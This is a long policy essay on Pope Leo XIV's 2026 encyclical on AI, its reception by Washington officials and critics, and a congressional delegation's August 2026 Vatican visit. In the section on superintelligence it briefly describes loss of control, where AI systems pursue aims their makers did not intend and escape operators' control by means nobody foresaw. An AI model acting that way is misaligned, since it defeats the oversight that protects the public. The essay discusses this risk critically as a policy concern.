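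Leo proposes retraining, new forms of taxation and a wider sharing of wealth between countries. *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, objects that retraining suits small-scale unemployment but would be useless against job losses on the scale AI companies hope for. Levin agrees that Leo's remedies would be too small if the economists who expect profound change are right.

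Retraining works only if there are other jobs that AI will not soon take as well. A bookkeeper who retrains as a paralegal gains little if law firms adopt the same systems a year later. But a government can tax the income from AI and share it out whether or not new jobs appear. Of Leo's remedies, taxation would therefore work best in the worst case, yet he gives no details of it.

### Power, data and wealth

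Leo applies the moral principle of the universal destination of goods to wealth and connects it with political power. He warns that those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable, with the apparent consent of people they have frightened or manipulated. Levin adds that AI could greatly help with this manipulation, a point Leo does not make. A company or government that controls the main sources of information could then take away people's freedoms and still win elections.

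For that reason, generosity by the owners would not satisfy Leo. If a company gave away half its profits but alone decided what a billion users would read about politics from its models, wealth would be better distributed without any change in who holds power. Leo asks for forms of cooperation in which different levels of society share responsibility for data, platforms and algorithms, so that a handful of actors cannot dictate to everyone else.

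In nos. 178–179 Leo discusses the dependence of poorer nations. A health ministry that runs its clinics on a foreign company's AI, for instance, may save lives but lose control of its patients' data. If the supplier raises its prices or leaves the country, the ministry may have no staff who can replace the system. Elsewhere Leo condemns the exploitation of workers in the AI supply chain and lists new kinds of exclusion, such as peoples' lack of access to basic technologies and the invasive surveillance of communities. Policies that would address these wrongs include local control of data, labour standards for suppliers and a share of the profits. Leo supports the general aim but leaves most of the terms open.

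Leo is less convincing when he describes a widening gap between nations. Average incomes in China, India and several other populous countries have grown faster than those in rich countries for decades, which has narrowed global inequality by many measures. AI could reverse this trend if the profits go mainly to the few countries where the leading companies are based. His argument about that danger is good and does not depend on the gap having already widened.

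### Transhumanism and human limits

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and perhaps death. Posthumanists, in Leo's sense, look forward to humanity evolving into something else. As Su explains, Leo discusses both movements in nos. 115–116 and objects to the premise that people can remove and transcend human imperfections. In the encyclical's introduction, he asks readers to accept human limits and weakness "without considering them an error to be corrected".

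This principle follows from the Pope's view of dignity. If people have equal worth whatever their abilities, someone with a disability or an ageing mind is not a defective human being. A society that treated ordinary limits as faults might also come to despise people who could not afford to fix them.

Levin is glad that Leo criticises unhealthy forms of transhumanism without condemning the whole movement, but shows that the principle settles little. Nearly everyone would accept the limits that the Special Olympics asks people to embrace. Cancer is also a weakness of the human body, and the Church strongly supports research to cure it. Dozens of cases between these two are harder, such as medicine to extend the normal human lifespan. Levin concludes that no simple rule is enough and that Leo will have to return to specific questions.

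The distinction between healing and enhancement helps in some of these cases, but not when a treatment does both. For example, a drug that slowed ageing would prevent dementia and heart disease and also lengthen life. Leo gives legislators a reason to protect disabled people from contempt and pressure, but little help in deciding whether to fund such a drug.

### The governance passage

Leo's general requests to governments are most concentrated in nos. 106–107. In no. 107 he discusses alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. He does not reject it, but he thinks it leaves out the question of whose values the systems will follow. If only their owners decide, he writes, those owners' moral vision will become "the invisible infrastructure of these systems". He makes four requests:

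- Open discussion of the ethical frameworks behind AI. A company would have to let outsiders examine and dispute the values it trains into a model. Publishing a document like Claude's constitution would meet part of this request.
- Shared standards of social justice. A company's framework would have to satisfy standards that the company had not written for itself. Leo does not say who should write or enforce them.
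- More active politics, capable of slowing things down while everything else accelerates.
- Protection for communities' chances to participate and ask questions. A town or a workforce would need a say before a system became too established to change.

Su's summary of Leo's discussion of AI adds two points that could more easily become law. Leo calls for effective oversight wherever AI affects fundamental rights or public goods. He also calls for responsibility to be defined at every stage of a system's life, as *Antiqua et Nova* does. A law on medical AI could do both by naming the parties responsible for training data, testing, installation and daily use, and by giving a regulator access to all of them.

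Haggstrom particularly praises no. 107 because it raises the possibility of slowing down. But Leo's sentence could support two very different policies. A government might delay the training of a more powerful model until independent experts had tested it, to prevent dangers that nobody yet understands. Or it might delay a hospital's use of an existing diagnostic tool while every interested group had its say. The second policy could lead to deaths, and well-organised groups could exploit it to protect themselves from competition. Leo needs a further principle to tell the two apart, and an obvious one would be to allow longer delays where the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse.

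### An example: replacing a claims department

Suppose an insurer employs 120 people to handle household and motor claims. It plans to give the work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The agents would read each claim, examine the photographs, check the policy, ask for missing documents and pay or refuse the claim. Ten employees would stay to supervise. The plan is legal, and customers would get answers in hours instead of weeks and pay slightly lower premiums.

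The company can close a department without violating human dignity, but it cannot treat the staff as worthless because a machine is faster. Dignity also matters for the customers. If the old staff handled ten claims each per day, the ten supervisors would face 1,200 claims a day. In an eight-hour shift, each supervisor would have four minutes per claim, which is too little to take real responsibility for it. If the agents could pay claims alone but could not refuse them, and one claim in six looked likely to be refused, each supervisor would have 24 minutes for every doubtful case. The second design would give customers a person who could listen to them, at little cost to the insurer.

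The common good is harder to apply. The insurer could argue that many thousands of customers gain a little while only 110 employees lose their jobs. Leo does not accept this reasoning when the gains depend on violating somebody's rights. Levin gives the example of two brothers who steal their sister's money and invest it at a huge profit, which makes the family richer but damages it as a family. But the insurer has not stolen anything, and an employee normally has no right to keep a particular job for ever. The common good still requires the company to consider more than its customers and shareholders. If it is the largest employer in a small town, closing the department may also lead shops to close and younger families to leave.

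The universal destination of goods applies to how the insurer shares the savings. If the agents learned from thousands of old files in which staff recorded how they judged difficult claims, the employees helped make the system that is replacing them and have a strong moral claim to part of what it earns. The insurer could pay them through larger severance packages or a share of the savings over several years. Leo's principle supports giving them a share but does not set the percentage.

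Under subsidiarity, the staff would take part in planning before the insurer signed a contract with the AI supplier, because they know which claims look fraudulent but are honest and which customers need a phone call. The insurer would also need the power to change the agents' settings. If only the supplier could change the threshold for suspecting fraud, a distant company would be deciding which of the town's claims for new roofs were paid.

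Solidarity would affect the timetable. The company could avoid most of the dismissals by letting the department shrink over three years as people retired or moved to other posts, though it would give up some of the savings. It would also have to think about future employees. People usually learn to judge hard claims by handling easy ones, so if the agents take all the easy claims, nobody will be qualified to replace the ten supervisors.

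Social justice starts with the people who are worst off. Among claimants, these may be tenants without receipts, migrants who write the language badly, and old people who cannot photograph the damage. The insurer should compare refusal rates for these groups before and after the change. The AI agents might treat them better, since the agents can answer in many languages at any hour and some human handlers are impatient or prejudiced. If so, concern for the weakest would favour automation, and the insurer would have to weigh that against the interests of its staff.

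Together, these principles would condemn the original plan, in which ten people nominally supervise everything and the owners keep nearly all the gains. They would probably permit a slower version with human review of refusals, a share for the staff and regular checks for discrimination. *Antiqua et Nova* favours AI that assists people, which adds a presumption in favour of keeping more than ten employees. Conscientious managers could still disagree about how many more.

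### The missing discussion of superintelligence

In No. 98 of the encyclical, Leo accurately describes how AI systems develop, which is good evidence that the Vatican understands AI. Some critics doubted that the Pope should write about the subject. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, reports that a Silicon Valley executive told The New York Times the Vatican could not have a position on AI because "they don't understand it".

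A more serious complaint is that Leo underestimates AI. Transformer found the letter dated, with too much about algorithmic bias, water use and data sovereignty, and nothing about AGI or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. One is loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people pursue aims their makers did not intend and nobody can stop them. Levin admired the encyclical but also thought the omission notable, and wanted another on the subject before AGI arrives. The Vatican had discussed AGI and catastrophic risk in *Antiqua et Nova* sixteen months before the encyclical, and Father Benanti had warned in Transformer against developing superintelligence without sufficient oversight.

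Haggstrom looks for the explanation in no. 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and do not understand what they produce. Haggstrom suggests that someone who believes this may easily assume that AI can never challenge humanity's position on earth. He particularly criticizes Leo's description of machine learning as "statistical adaptation", replying that the human brain also consists of simple parts, yet intelligence emerges from them. He grants that a pope can answer by appealing to the immortal soul, which makes Leo's position coherent, though Haggstrom thinks it is mistaken. Su reports a related criticism from Yuval Levin, who found Leo's negative definition of AI too narrow and dismissive to allow for how much the technology could change the world.

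No. 99 may help explain the omission but does not justify it. A system without feelings or a conscience could still escape its operators' control if it can pursue a goal by means they did not foresee and cannot block. Everything Leo writes about joy, love and moral judgment could be true of such a system, and it could still do enormous harm. Catholic doctrine does not prevent discussion of this danger either. *Antiqua et Nova* contains much the same account of intelligence, yet it warns that people might lose control.

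It is also unclear how much of no. 99 applies to future systems. Levin thinks Leo denies that AI is conscious now while leaving open whether later models could suffer. Leo's use of the present tense supports this reading, as does his remark in no. 98 that any statement about AI may quickly go out of date. But some of his reasons, such as AI's lack of a body and of relationships through which to mature, would also apply to better versions of the same technology.

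Some readers welcomed Leo's restraint. The Contrarian's *The Pope Is Not Impressed by Your Bots* praised him for avoiding both apocalyptic and utopian talk about AI. A reader who replied to Transformer argued that nobody knows whether progress will continue or level off, and that warnings that sound exaggerated could backfire. Such uncertainty is a good reason not to predict a catastrophe, but Leo could still have discussed one as a possibility rather than leaving the subject out, since governments prepare for many disasters that may never happen.

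The better defence is that several of Leo's requests would reduce the risk of losing control of AI, whatever he had in mind when he proposed them. These include an international agreement to curb the race and political institutions able to slow development. They would not be enough. Another comment published with Transformer's article suggested that the head of an AI company would rather hear a lecture on water consumption than a demand for independent evaluation before any frontier model's release. Leo admits that designers do not fully understand their systems. It follows naturally that testing for dangerous abilities should be required, but he does not draw that conclusion.

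Haggstrom also thinks AI very likely generated large parts of the encyclical, and cites separate reports by Daniel Filan and by a writer called Linch, who thought Claude was the most likely assistant. He does not object to AI help with drafting in general, but he is uneasy about AI influencing advice on how humanity should deal with AI. Even if the reports are correct, Leo is responsible for every sentence under his own principle, because he signed the letter.

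### Are the principles too general?

A second weakness, as the claims department shows, is that Leo's principles identify who deserves consideration and rule out the worst plans but do not settle how to weigh competing legitimate interests. Transformer makes the same complaint about his economics, and Levin about his treatment of human limits. Su points out that people who follow debates on AI ethics will recognise many of the recommendations. She thinks Leo's distinctive contribution is to place them within a much older body of moral teaching and give them its authority.

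One reply is that principles can be useful without producing a single answer. The rule that a judge must be impartial bars the defendant's brother from hearing the case, even though it doesn't determine the verdict. Leo's principles similarly rule out a weapon whose killings nobody is accountable for, or a refusal of benefits that no person will reconsider. Where the principles leave several acceptable policies, elected governments can choose among them, as Leo intended when he declined to offer technical solutions.

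The comparison with *Rerum Novarum* weakens the reply. Su writes that Leo XIII's proposals on wages, unions and working hours later produced results. She also points out that he wrote towards the end of the first industrial revolution, whereas Leo XIV is writing near the start of the AI age. By 1891 workers had lived with factories for generations and had formed unions that a pope could defend. Leo XIV had less experience to draw on, which excuses some of the vagueness but not all of it. Independent testing of models, public reporting of accidents and a right to human review were familiar proposals by 2026, and he could have endorsed them without designing the laws himself.

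## How Washington received the Pope's advice, May 2025 to July 2026

In May 2025, a year before Leo published his encyclical, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on the scale AI would require, and that he thought the Church was. According to the National Catholic Register's *US ‘Welcomes’ Vatican Input on AI Regulation, Says Ambassador Burch* (2026), he also said such leadership could be one of the most profound and positive things Leo did for the world.

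Vance, a convert to Catholicism, expected the Church to supply moral guidance while the government promoted the AI industry. He was not offering the Pope a say in policy. That February he had urged other governments not to "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". This division of roles could work only as long as the Church did not call for regulation.

In June 2025 the American bishops sent congressional leaders a letter asking for a regulatory framework for AI. In the letter, published by the National Catholic Reporter, they described themselves as "not technical experts, but pastors." Catholic News Agency noted at the time that the House had just passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.

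### The Iran dispute and Rubio's visit

In April 2026, Donald Trump attacked Leo for calling for peace while the United States was fighting in Iran. Vance told Fox News that the Vatican should "stick to matters of morality" and leave public policy to the president. He soon softened this. PBS News reports that at an event in Athens, Georgia, he welcomed Leo's comments even where he disagreed, though he still disputed Leo's statement that God does not hear the prayers of those who make war.

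The Pope and the President were arguing about a war in which the American military was already using AI, the technology Leo was about to address. AI itself was not a subject of their dispute. Contending Modernities, a University of Notre Dame site, names Palantir and Anthropic as the main companies behind American targeting in Iran. Palantir's Maven system planned and ranked targets, and Anthropic's Claude analysed data.

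On 5 May, Brian Burch, the US ambassador to the Holy See, spoke to reporters, mainly about AI, after a conference in Rome on AI and the future of work. He said the United States wanted to cooperate with other governments on AI and would "welcome, certainly, the input of the Holy See". He denied that any rift would stop Washington from listening to Leo, and hoped that a papal trip to the United States would include Silicon Valley.

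Burch was friendly but promised nothing. When reporters asked whether the United States would sign an international AI agreement brokered by the Vatican, he replied that the answer was "in the details". He described the Vatican's comments on regulation as "largely pastoral", meaning that they concerned universal principles. He had already explained the administration's disagreements with the Church on immigration by saying that the two might agree on an end but differ on the means. Officials could use the same reasoning to praise whatever Leo wrote about AI without adopting any of it.

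Secretary of State Marco Rubio, the most senior American visitor of 2026, went to the Vatican two days later and spent about two hours there, with Leo and with Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Holy See's secretary of state. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Aides cite friendly meeting as Rubio aims to mend U.S. ties* gives both governments' summaries. The Vatican mentioned countries suffering from war, political tension and humanitarian crises. The State Department mentioned the Middle East, the Western Hemisphere and religious freedom. Neither mentioned AI, and Rubio didn't mention it when he described his plans beforehand. Somebody may have raised it in private, but nothing on the public record shows that Rubio asked the Pope about it.

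The administration had other reasons to repair relations. Parolin said the Americans had asked for the meeting. Father Antonio Spadaro, a Vatican official, pointed to the midterm elections and the need to win back Catholic voters. A poll for The Washington Post, ABC News and Ipsos had put Trump's support among American Catholics at 38%, ten points lower than in 2024.

### Praise from Vance, objections from his colleagues

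The Associated Press (2026) expected Leo XIV's forthcoming encyclical to cause new friction, because Christopher Olah of Anthropic was to help launch it and Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using that company's products. When reporters asked Vance about the encyclical at a White House briefing on 19 May, he said it would be very important and that he would probably agree with some of it and not the rest. They also asked whether the government should review new AI models before release, and he answered that Trump was "pro-innovation" and wanted to win the AI race.

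The day after publication, Vance called the letter "very profound" in an interview with NBC News, though he had read only parts of it and some summaries. He argued that moral principles never change but that their application must change with the world. For example, he said new weapons require the Church to update its doctrine of just war, and new ways of interacting require it to rethink its social teaching. He was glad that Leo had tried, but he did not endorse any of Leo's requests.

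Interior Secretary Doug Burgum was less polite. When a Fox Business host asked him why the Pope was commenting on AI, he said he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role", according to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI*. He then talked about electricity prices and the need for more power plants.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to certain models that might threaten security. The order is unlikely to have resulted from the Pope's influence, although *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent*, published in the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, presented it that way. Trump had been due to sign it on 21 May, four days before the encyclical appeared, but had postponed it for fear of slowing American companies. The reported reason for drafting the order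 was Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. The encyclical may still have made signing a little easier.

### Sacks on censorship and surveillance

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and now co-chair of the President's science council, had been a leading opponent of signing in May, according to a Politico report cited by MRC Free Speech America (2026), an advocacy group that sides with him. He agreed with Leo that AI must serve human dignity but objected to the remedy. On X, he asked what would prevent governments that receive sweeping power over AI in the name of safety from using it to "censor, surveil, and control citizens", and called this "the real alignment problem". Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalists Are Unhappy With The Pope’s Anti AI Crusade* quotes a longer version, in which he predicted that AI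 oversight bodies would develop like social media companies' "trust and safety" teams and become censors.

Sacks has a point about incentives, because an agency that can hold back a model until its makers change how it behaves could also demand changes for political reasons. People who admired the encyclical had similar fears. Nicol Turner Lee, a scholar of technology policy at the Brookings Institution, found it powerful but warned that if government alone oversees AI tools, officials could use them to increase surveillance and identify people they consider outsiders. Leo also writes that the state should not absorb the individual or the family.

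But the danger depends on what officials are empowered to do. Sacks's warning applies most strongly to officials who rule on which statements are false, because they have to judge people's opinions. Testing whether a model helps people attack a power grid requires no such judgment. In CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, Benjamin Jensen praised Leo for opening a debate that American politicians had failed to hold, and recommended new investment in institutions that fight misinformation. He wanted an independent body outside government to flag falsehoods, which would meet part of Sacks's objection.

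Sacks also left out laws that restrain governments. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over mass surveillance of Americans, the government was a customer and had not been given new powers over AI in the name of safety. Only the company's contract terms restricted it. A law against such surveillance would be AI regulation, and it would protect citizens from what Sacks fears.

### Thiel and the race with China

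Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, made the harshest attack. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June, he accused Leo of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent", as Walters (2026) reported for CNN in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*. The audience laughed. Thiel argued that American policymakers might listen to the encyclical but Chinese leaders would not, so it could slow only the United States in the race to build advanced AI, which would benefit China. By September he was instead calling Leo a "useful idiot", for the same reason, according to Constantin (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*.

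Thiel is probably right that Beijing will not take direction from a pope. But his conclusion also requires that following Leo would make the United States lose its lead, which is implausible for many of Leo's requests. Age limits on social media or human review of refused insurance claims would not delay the training of a stronger model. A pause in development could, and its effect on the lead would depend on its length. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese AI would match the abilities of Mythos in six months to a year. On that estimate, the United States could run a few weeks of safety tests before each release and stay ahead, but a year's halt might erase its lead. Leo also asked for an international framework, which is the usual way to avoid slowing only one side. Thiel's best reply would be that no such framework existed and that Leo had not explained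 how to get China to join.

The Catholic scholars the National Catholic Reporter consulted mostly responded to Thiel's attitude. Massimo Faggioli, a Church historian at Villanova University, described it as a wartime mentality in which anyone who is not helping us must be working for the enemy. Daniel Rober of Sacred Heart University thought Thiel meant to provoke, and worried more about Thiel's influence on Catholics such as Vance. Thiel once employed Vance and gave $15 million to a group backing his 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance says Thiel played a large part in his becoming Catholic. But Vance's public comments on the encyclical were much closer to Burch's than to Thiel's.

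Thiel also had a religious objection. He had lectured on the Antichrist in Rome in March, and on 13 July he and Sam Wolfe published an essay in First Things called "The Pope and the Antichrist". According to Fortune (2026), they imagine the Antichrist as a benevolent administrator who talks of safety, ethics and global coordination, and who uses the fear of extinction to justify sweeping authority. Fortune objected that this figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Tuddenham (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that in October Thiel was still describing AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government".

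Without the theology, this is a serious concern about power. Any enforceable international limit on AI needs inspectors, and somebody has to control the inspectors. But the same concern applies to nuclear inspections, which have not produced a world government. A world government would also go against Leo's principle of subsidiarity.

### The case that the Pope and the populist right agree

Other conservatives presented the encyclical as support for their own views. Devan Patel, who runs an advisory firm working between Washington, Silicon Valley and Rome, attended the launch. He argued in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026) that Leo and the American populist right share a practical framework. In his account, both distrust Silicon Valley's promises to perfect human beings, prefer jobs that can support a family to permanent assistance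 for displaced workers, and want legislators to protect children online. He thought two proposals in Congress reflected the same concerns. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would give AI developers a duty of care towards minors, and the CHATBOT Act would strengthen parents' control over children's use of AI.

Patel's case is strong on children. He admits that Leo and Trump differ over military AI and over the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies, but says these disagreements are not fatal. Yet these are two of the subjects on which Leo asks the most of governments. Patel also wants the United States to rally other countries, with the Holy See as a partner, to prevent a world that runs on Chinese technology. But Leo's call to "disarm" AI covers the pursuit of geopolitical dominance by any country, including the United States. A Republican could sincerely support Leo on chatbots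 for children and reject his position on the arms race, but would be agreeing with only part of the letter.

Dean Ball, the organising author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who has since left the government and criticised it, thought Leo had spent too much effort on policy. He wrote that people are building machines that surpass them at the kinds of thinking they value most, and that this will be "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He wanted the Church to say what remains distinctively human after that, but thought Leo had cast it as a "European technocratic regulatory advocate". Letters from Leo's *‘The Grand Humbling’*, which reports his criticism, replies that most of the encyclical is about human meaning. That is true by length, but Ball was objecting to what the encyclical says about human distinctiveness. If Leo's case for it depends on AI never really thinking, it offers little to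 a reader who believes that AI already does.

Some American critics faulted Leo for asking for regulation, but the same newsletter describes another who wanted him to go further. The Catholic editor Matthew Walther, writing in The New York Times, called AI "unambiguously evil" and thought Leo was naive to want it managed instead of telling people to resist it.

### From the encyclical to Congress

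On the day Trump signed his order, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what the encyclical meant for AI policy, as Desciak (2026), in *Jesuits to Congress*, reported. Father Chris Kellerman, who directs the conference's work on justice and ecology, wrote the letter as a digest for members of Congress who would not read 42,000 words. In America Magazine he summarised its aims. He wanted Congress to ensure that AI would:

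- support the human person;
- protect "our common home", the popes' phrase for the natural environment;
- protect children;
- help to solve social inequality instead of making it worse.

The letter also has sections on defence and workers' rights. Kellerman planned to follow it with meetings on Capitol Hill, local meetings between legislators and Jesuit institutions, and alerts asking supporters to contact Congress about particular bills. He saw a "real hunger" for moral guidance among lawmakers, who mostly heard about AI from entrepreneurs and the heads of large companies. He also saw an opportunity because neither party yet had a fixed position.

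The aims, stated this generally, were easy to accept, since nobody in Congress campaigns against protecting children. The hard question in Washington was whether a national AI law should override state laws, which accounted for nearly all the existing rules. Kellerman noted that Leo had not entered that debate. This kept both parties willing to talk, but a legislator could agree with every item in his summary and be no closer to deciding how to vote.

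Catholic policy staff were working on specific bills. Anthony Granado, who represents the US bishops' conference in Washington, backed the Kids Online Safety Act as a "good start". The bill would require platforms to add safety features for minors and give parents more control, and would cover chatbots and recommendation algorithms. In National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, Granado described meeting parents whose children had died by suicide and warned that some users believe a chatbot is a real person.

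Minnesota's Catholic conference had supported two measures. Legislators passed one that requires a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account, but did not pass one that would have banned recreational chatbots for minors. Jason Adkins, the conference's director, said legislative staff had asked for a study group on the encyclical.

Granado warned that replacing employees without supporting them would harm families, communities and the economy. The most relevant federal bill was the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner had introduced in November 2025. It would make employers report the jobs they cut because of AI. Without those figures, Congress would struggle to tell whether retraining or a new tax was the right response, though reporting alone would not prevent job cuts.

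Both federal bills predated the encyclical, so Leo inspired neither, but he did get people in Washington to listen to the Catholic staff. Granado said everyone he talked to was excited about the Pope, though such conversations are his job. He too said only that he hoped the listening would lead to action.

### Tabassi's forecast

Elham Tabassi, who directs the AI initiative at the Brookings Institution, did not think the encyclical would drive "any sort of legislation or anything", as she said in *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026), a Brookings podcast episode dated 4 June. Leo sets out principles and aspirations, she said, but not the details that regulators need to evaluate systems and manage risks. She thought he could still change the basis of the discussion. Americans talked about AI mostly as a race to win, and she hoped the encyclical would make them ask what AI would do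 for people.

The Kids Online Safety Act supports her view. It had 76 co-sponsors from both parties but had been stuck in the Senate since 2025. Its supporters already had moral arguments and public sympathy, so one more endorsement, even a pope's, seems unlikely to have got it passed. By the end of July 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI.

In September, McLellan (2026) contrasted Tabassi's doubt with the encyclical's growing support, including from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who wrote that it laid "a strong foundation" for the work ahead. Gates's essay is consistent with Tabassi's forecast, though, because she had expected the encyclical to influence discussion and doubted its effect on statutes.

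Another Brookings article suggests that historians may decades from now count Leo's moral leadership among the causes of stronger digital oversight. Leo XIII's letter *Rerum Novarum* offers a precedent. According to Fortune (2026), John A. Ryan, an American priest and economist, argued for businesses owned by their workers or customers and later became an important adviser on the New Deal, which promoted farmers' cooperatives, rural electric associations and credit unions. But the New Deal began more than forty years after the letter, and it took an economist to connect the teaching with policy. A similar delay would be much too long at the speed AI was developing in 2026.

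The venture capitalist Bill Gurley rejected the precedent. He pointed out that since Leo XIII wrote, child labour in the United States has fallen from 18% to zero, the rate of deaths at work has fallen to a fortieth of what it was, and most of humanity has escaped poverty. He concluded that Leo XIII had been completely wrong about industry. Economic growth deserves much of the credit for these gains, but so do child labour laws, safety rules and trade unions. Leo XIII supported measures of this kind, so the figures support his position at least as well as they support Gurley's.

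### Should a pope advise a legislature?

Burgum's joke about "tech editorializing" raises the question of whether Church leaders have the expertise to advise on AI. Leo is not an engineer or an economist, and the bishops volunteered that they were not technical experts. Kellerman answered that members of Congress are not AI experts either and need several kinds of advice. He said the Church should not give instructions on technical matters, but it should also not offer principles too vague for lawmakers to use.

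This works for questions about values, since a computer scientist is no better placed than a pope to say whether a person's worth depends on output. But moral advice often relies on factual claims. If Leo is wrong about how capable AI systems may become, he may direct legislators to the smaller dangers, even if his values are sound. Lawmakers should check his account of the technology as they would any other witness's.

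They should also ask about his interests. America Magazine, a Jesuit publication, called the Church's voice on AI "unbiased", which is too generous. The Church runs schools and hospitals that buy technology, and the Holy See has diplomatic interests, including in Beijing. But the Church doesn't sell AI models, which was a real advantage among the people advising Congress in 2026.

The objection about church and state is legally weaker than it sounds. The First Amendment forbids Congress to establish a religion, but it also protects the right of everyone, including bishops and Jesuits, to speak and to petition the government. In *Harris v. McRae* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a law does not establish a religion merely because it coincides with that religion's teaching. Congress may listen to a pope, and may follow his advice if the resulting law has a secular purpose and does not require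 anyone to accept his faith.

Vance gave the political version of this objection in April, when he told the Vatican to keep to morality. The introduction to Leo's encyclical addresses it. As Georgetown University's *Pope Leo XIV Laid Out His Vision for AI* recounts, Leo recalls that people also questioned the Church's right to speak on worldly matters in 1891, and replies that preaching the Gospel "cannot overlook the concrete lives of people". Vance's boundary is also hard to apply to AI, because whether a machine may choose whom to kill is a question of both morality and defence procurement. Leo does not accept Burch's gentler boundary either. He writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough, and asks for "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. Officials can't fairly describe those requests as purely pastoral, though they can reject them.

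Politicians also tend to invoke the boundary between religion and politics when they dislike the advice. Vance wanted the Pope's moral leadership on AI but resented it on Iran. A Democrat who quotes Leo on inequality may object just as quickly when the bishops lobby on abortion. It would be more consistent to hear religious leaders on every subject and judge each argument on its merits.

The pluralism objection is the hardest of the three to answer. As Su notes, Leo's account of the person begins with the belief that God created human beings in his own image. Many Americans do not share that belief, and a democratic government should be able to justify its laws to them. Enthusiasm outside the Church, such as the "I'm not even Catholic" posts that Fauria (2026) collected, shows that people liked the message but does not justify laws based on it.

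A better reply is that people can reach many of Leo's conclusions from other premises. The Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse starts from human rights and finds that his view of AI governance converges with the encyclical. He sees the same convergence in speeches by Pedro Sánchez, Spain's Socialist prime minister, who argues from social democracy. Risse thinks Sánchez is more specific than Leo about institutions. But this agreement is much stronger on oversight and the concentration of power than on, for example, Leo's view that people should accept their bodily limits. A legislator who follows the Pope on such points is relying on theology.

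Secular advisers also rely on disputed premises, and some advisers who oppose regulation make religious arguments. Thiel's case against regulation includes a theory of the Antichrist. A rule excluding religious arguments from the AI debate would have to exclude his as well as Leo's. It is simpler to hear both, provided that legislators then give the public reasons that don't depend on religion. Adkins gives such a reason for keeping people involved in medical decisions. He says an insurer that wants to save money may use AI to refuse treatment based on probabilities, without anyone assessing the patient.

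## What happened at the Vatican in August 2026

The House delegation saw the Pope at his general audience on Wednesday 12 August 2026. At about the same time, its members also met Monsignor Daniel Pacho of the Secretariat of State and, separately, an AI expert. The three encounters differed in format and subject, but press coverage tended to treat them as one.

Most of the evidence comes from two participants, Ro Khanna and Raja Krishnamoorthi. Khanna (2026) gave the earliest account by a participant in a letter of 13 August to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and named the people he met. Krishnamoorthi's office published a press release on 19 August about a present he gave the Pope, and Khanna's office described the trip in a longer release on 21 August. The Holy See's published record of the general audience does not mention the Americans.

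Khanna's staff opened their press release by calling the encounter "a meeting with Pope Leo XIV." Two sentences later they wrote that the delegation had attended the general audience, which is a much less exclusive occasion. This detail is especially trustworthy because congressional offices write press releases to make their members look good, and staff trying to present the visit as a private summit would have left it out.

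### The date

On Friday 21 August, Khanna's office wrote that the visit had taken place "last week", which places it between 10 and 16 August. That week's general audience was on Wednesday 12 August, according to the Holy See Press Office's *L'Udienza Generale* (2026).

The date of a baseball game independently confirms that the audience took place on 12 August. Krishnamoorthi recalled the Pope telling him that the Chicago White Sox, Leo's favourite team, had lost "the night before, on Pope Leo Day at Rate Field". The Catholic Register (2026) reports that the White Sox played their Pope-themed game on 11 August and lost 5–4 to the Cincinnati Reds in the tenth inning. Word&Way's *Pope Leo Hat Giveaway Turns White Sox Game Into the Church* (2026) gives the same date, a Tuesday. Chicago is seven hours behind Rome, so even if the game had ended at 11 p.m., it would have been 6 a.m. at the Vatican,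 and Leo would have had four hours to learn the score before the audience.

Andersen dates the visit to 13 August in the Swedish report that the United States had turned to the Pope for advice. That date is wrong for the encounter with Leo but could be right for another part of the visit, because Khanna's office did not date the meetings with Pacho and the expert. In his letter of the 13th, Khanna wrote that he had "recently" met the Pope, Pacho and Father Paolo Benanti, so he had seen all three by then, but he could have met one of the two priests that same Thursday. Or Andersen may have taken the date from the letter or from other press coverage.

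### The trip and its members

The Vatican visit was part of a European trip with stops in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Khanna's office gave the trip's purposes as shared national security priorities, competition with China, and possible further collaboration on economic security and AI. It did not say how long the members spent in each country or whom they met in Germany and the United Kingdom. Andersen does not mention the wider trip or these purposes, and says the delegation went to the Vatican because AI was developing fast and raising large ethical questions. The purposes Khanna's office gave suggest a broader and more ordinary trip by legislators who work on China.

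Three participants can be named. Khanna certainly took part, since his office wrote that he "co-led" the delegation. It did not identify the other leader, but Andersen names Dan Newhouse. Krishnamoorthi was almost certainly a member too. His office did not mention the delegation, but he was at the Vatican on the same day and sits with Khanna and Newhouse on the House Select Committee on China.

All three belong to that committee, so the trip may have been committee business, but Khanna's personal office announced it and did not say who had organised or paid for it. *Press Releases* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, lists nothing about the European trip between late July and 10 September. The committee's Democrats have publicised such travel before. *Select Committee Leads High-Level Asia-Pacific CODEL Amid Rising Strategic Tensions* (2025) described a visit to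 the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore by a congressional delegation, or "CODEL".

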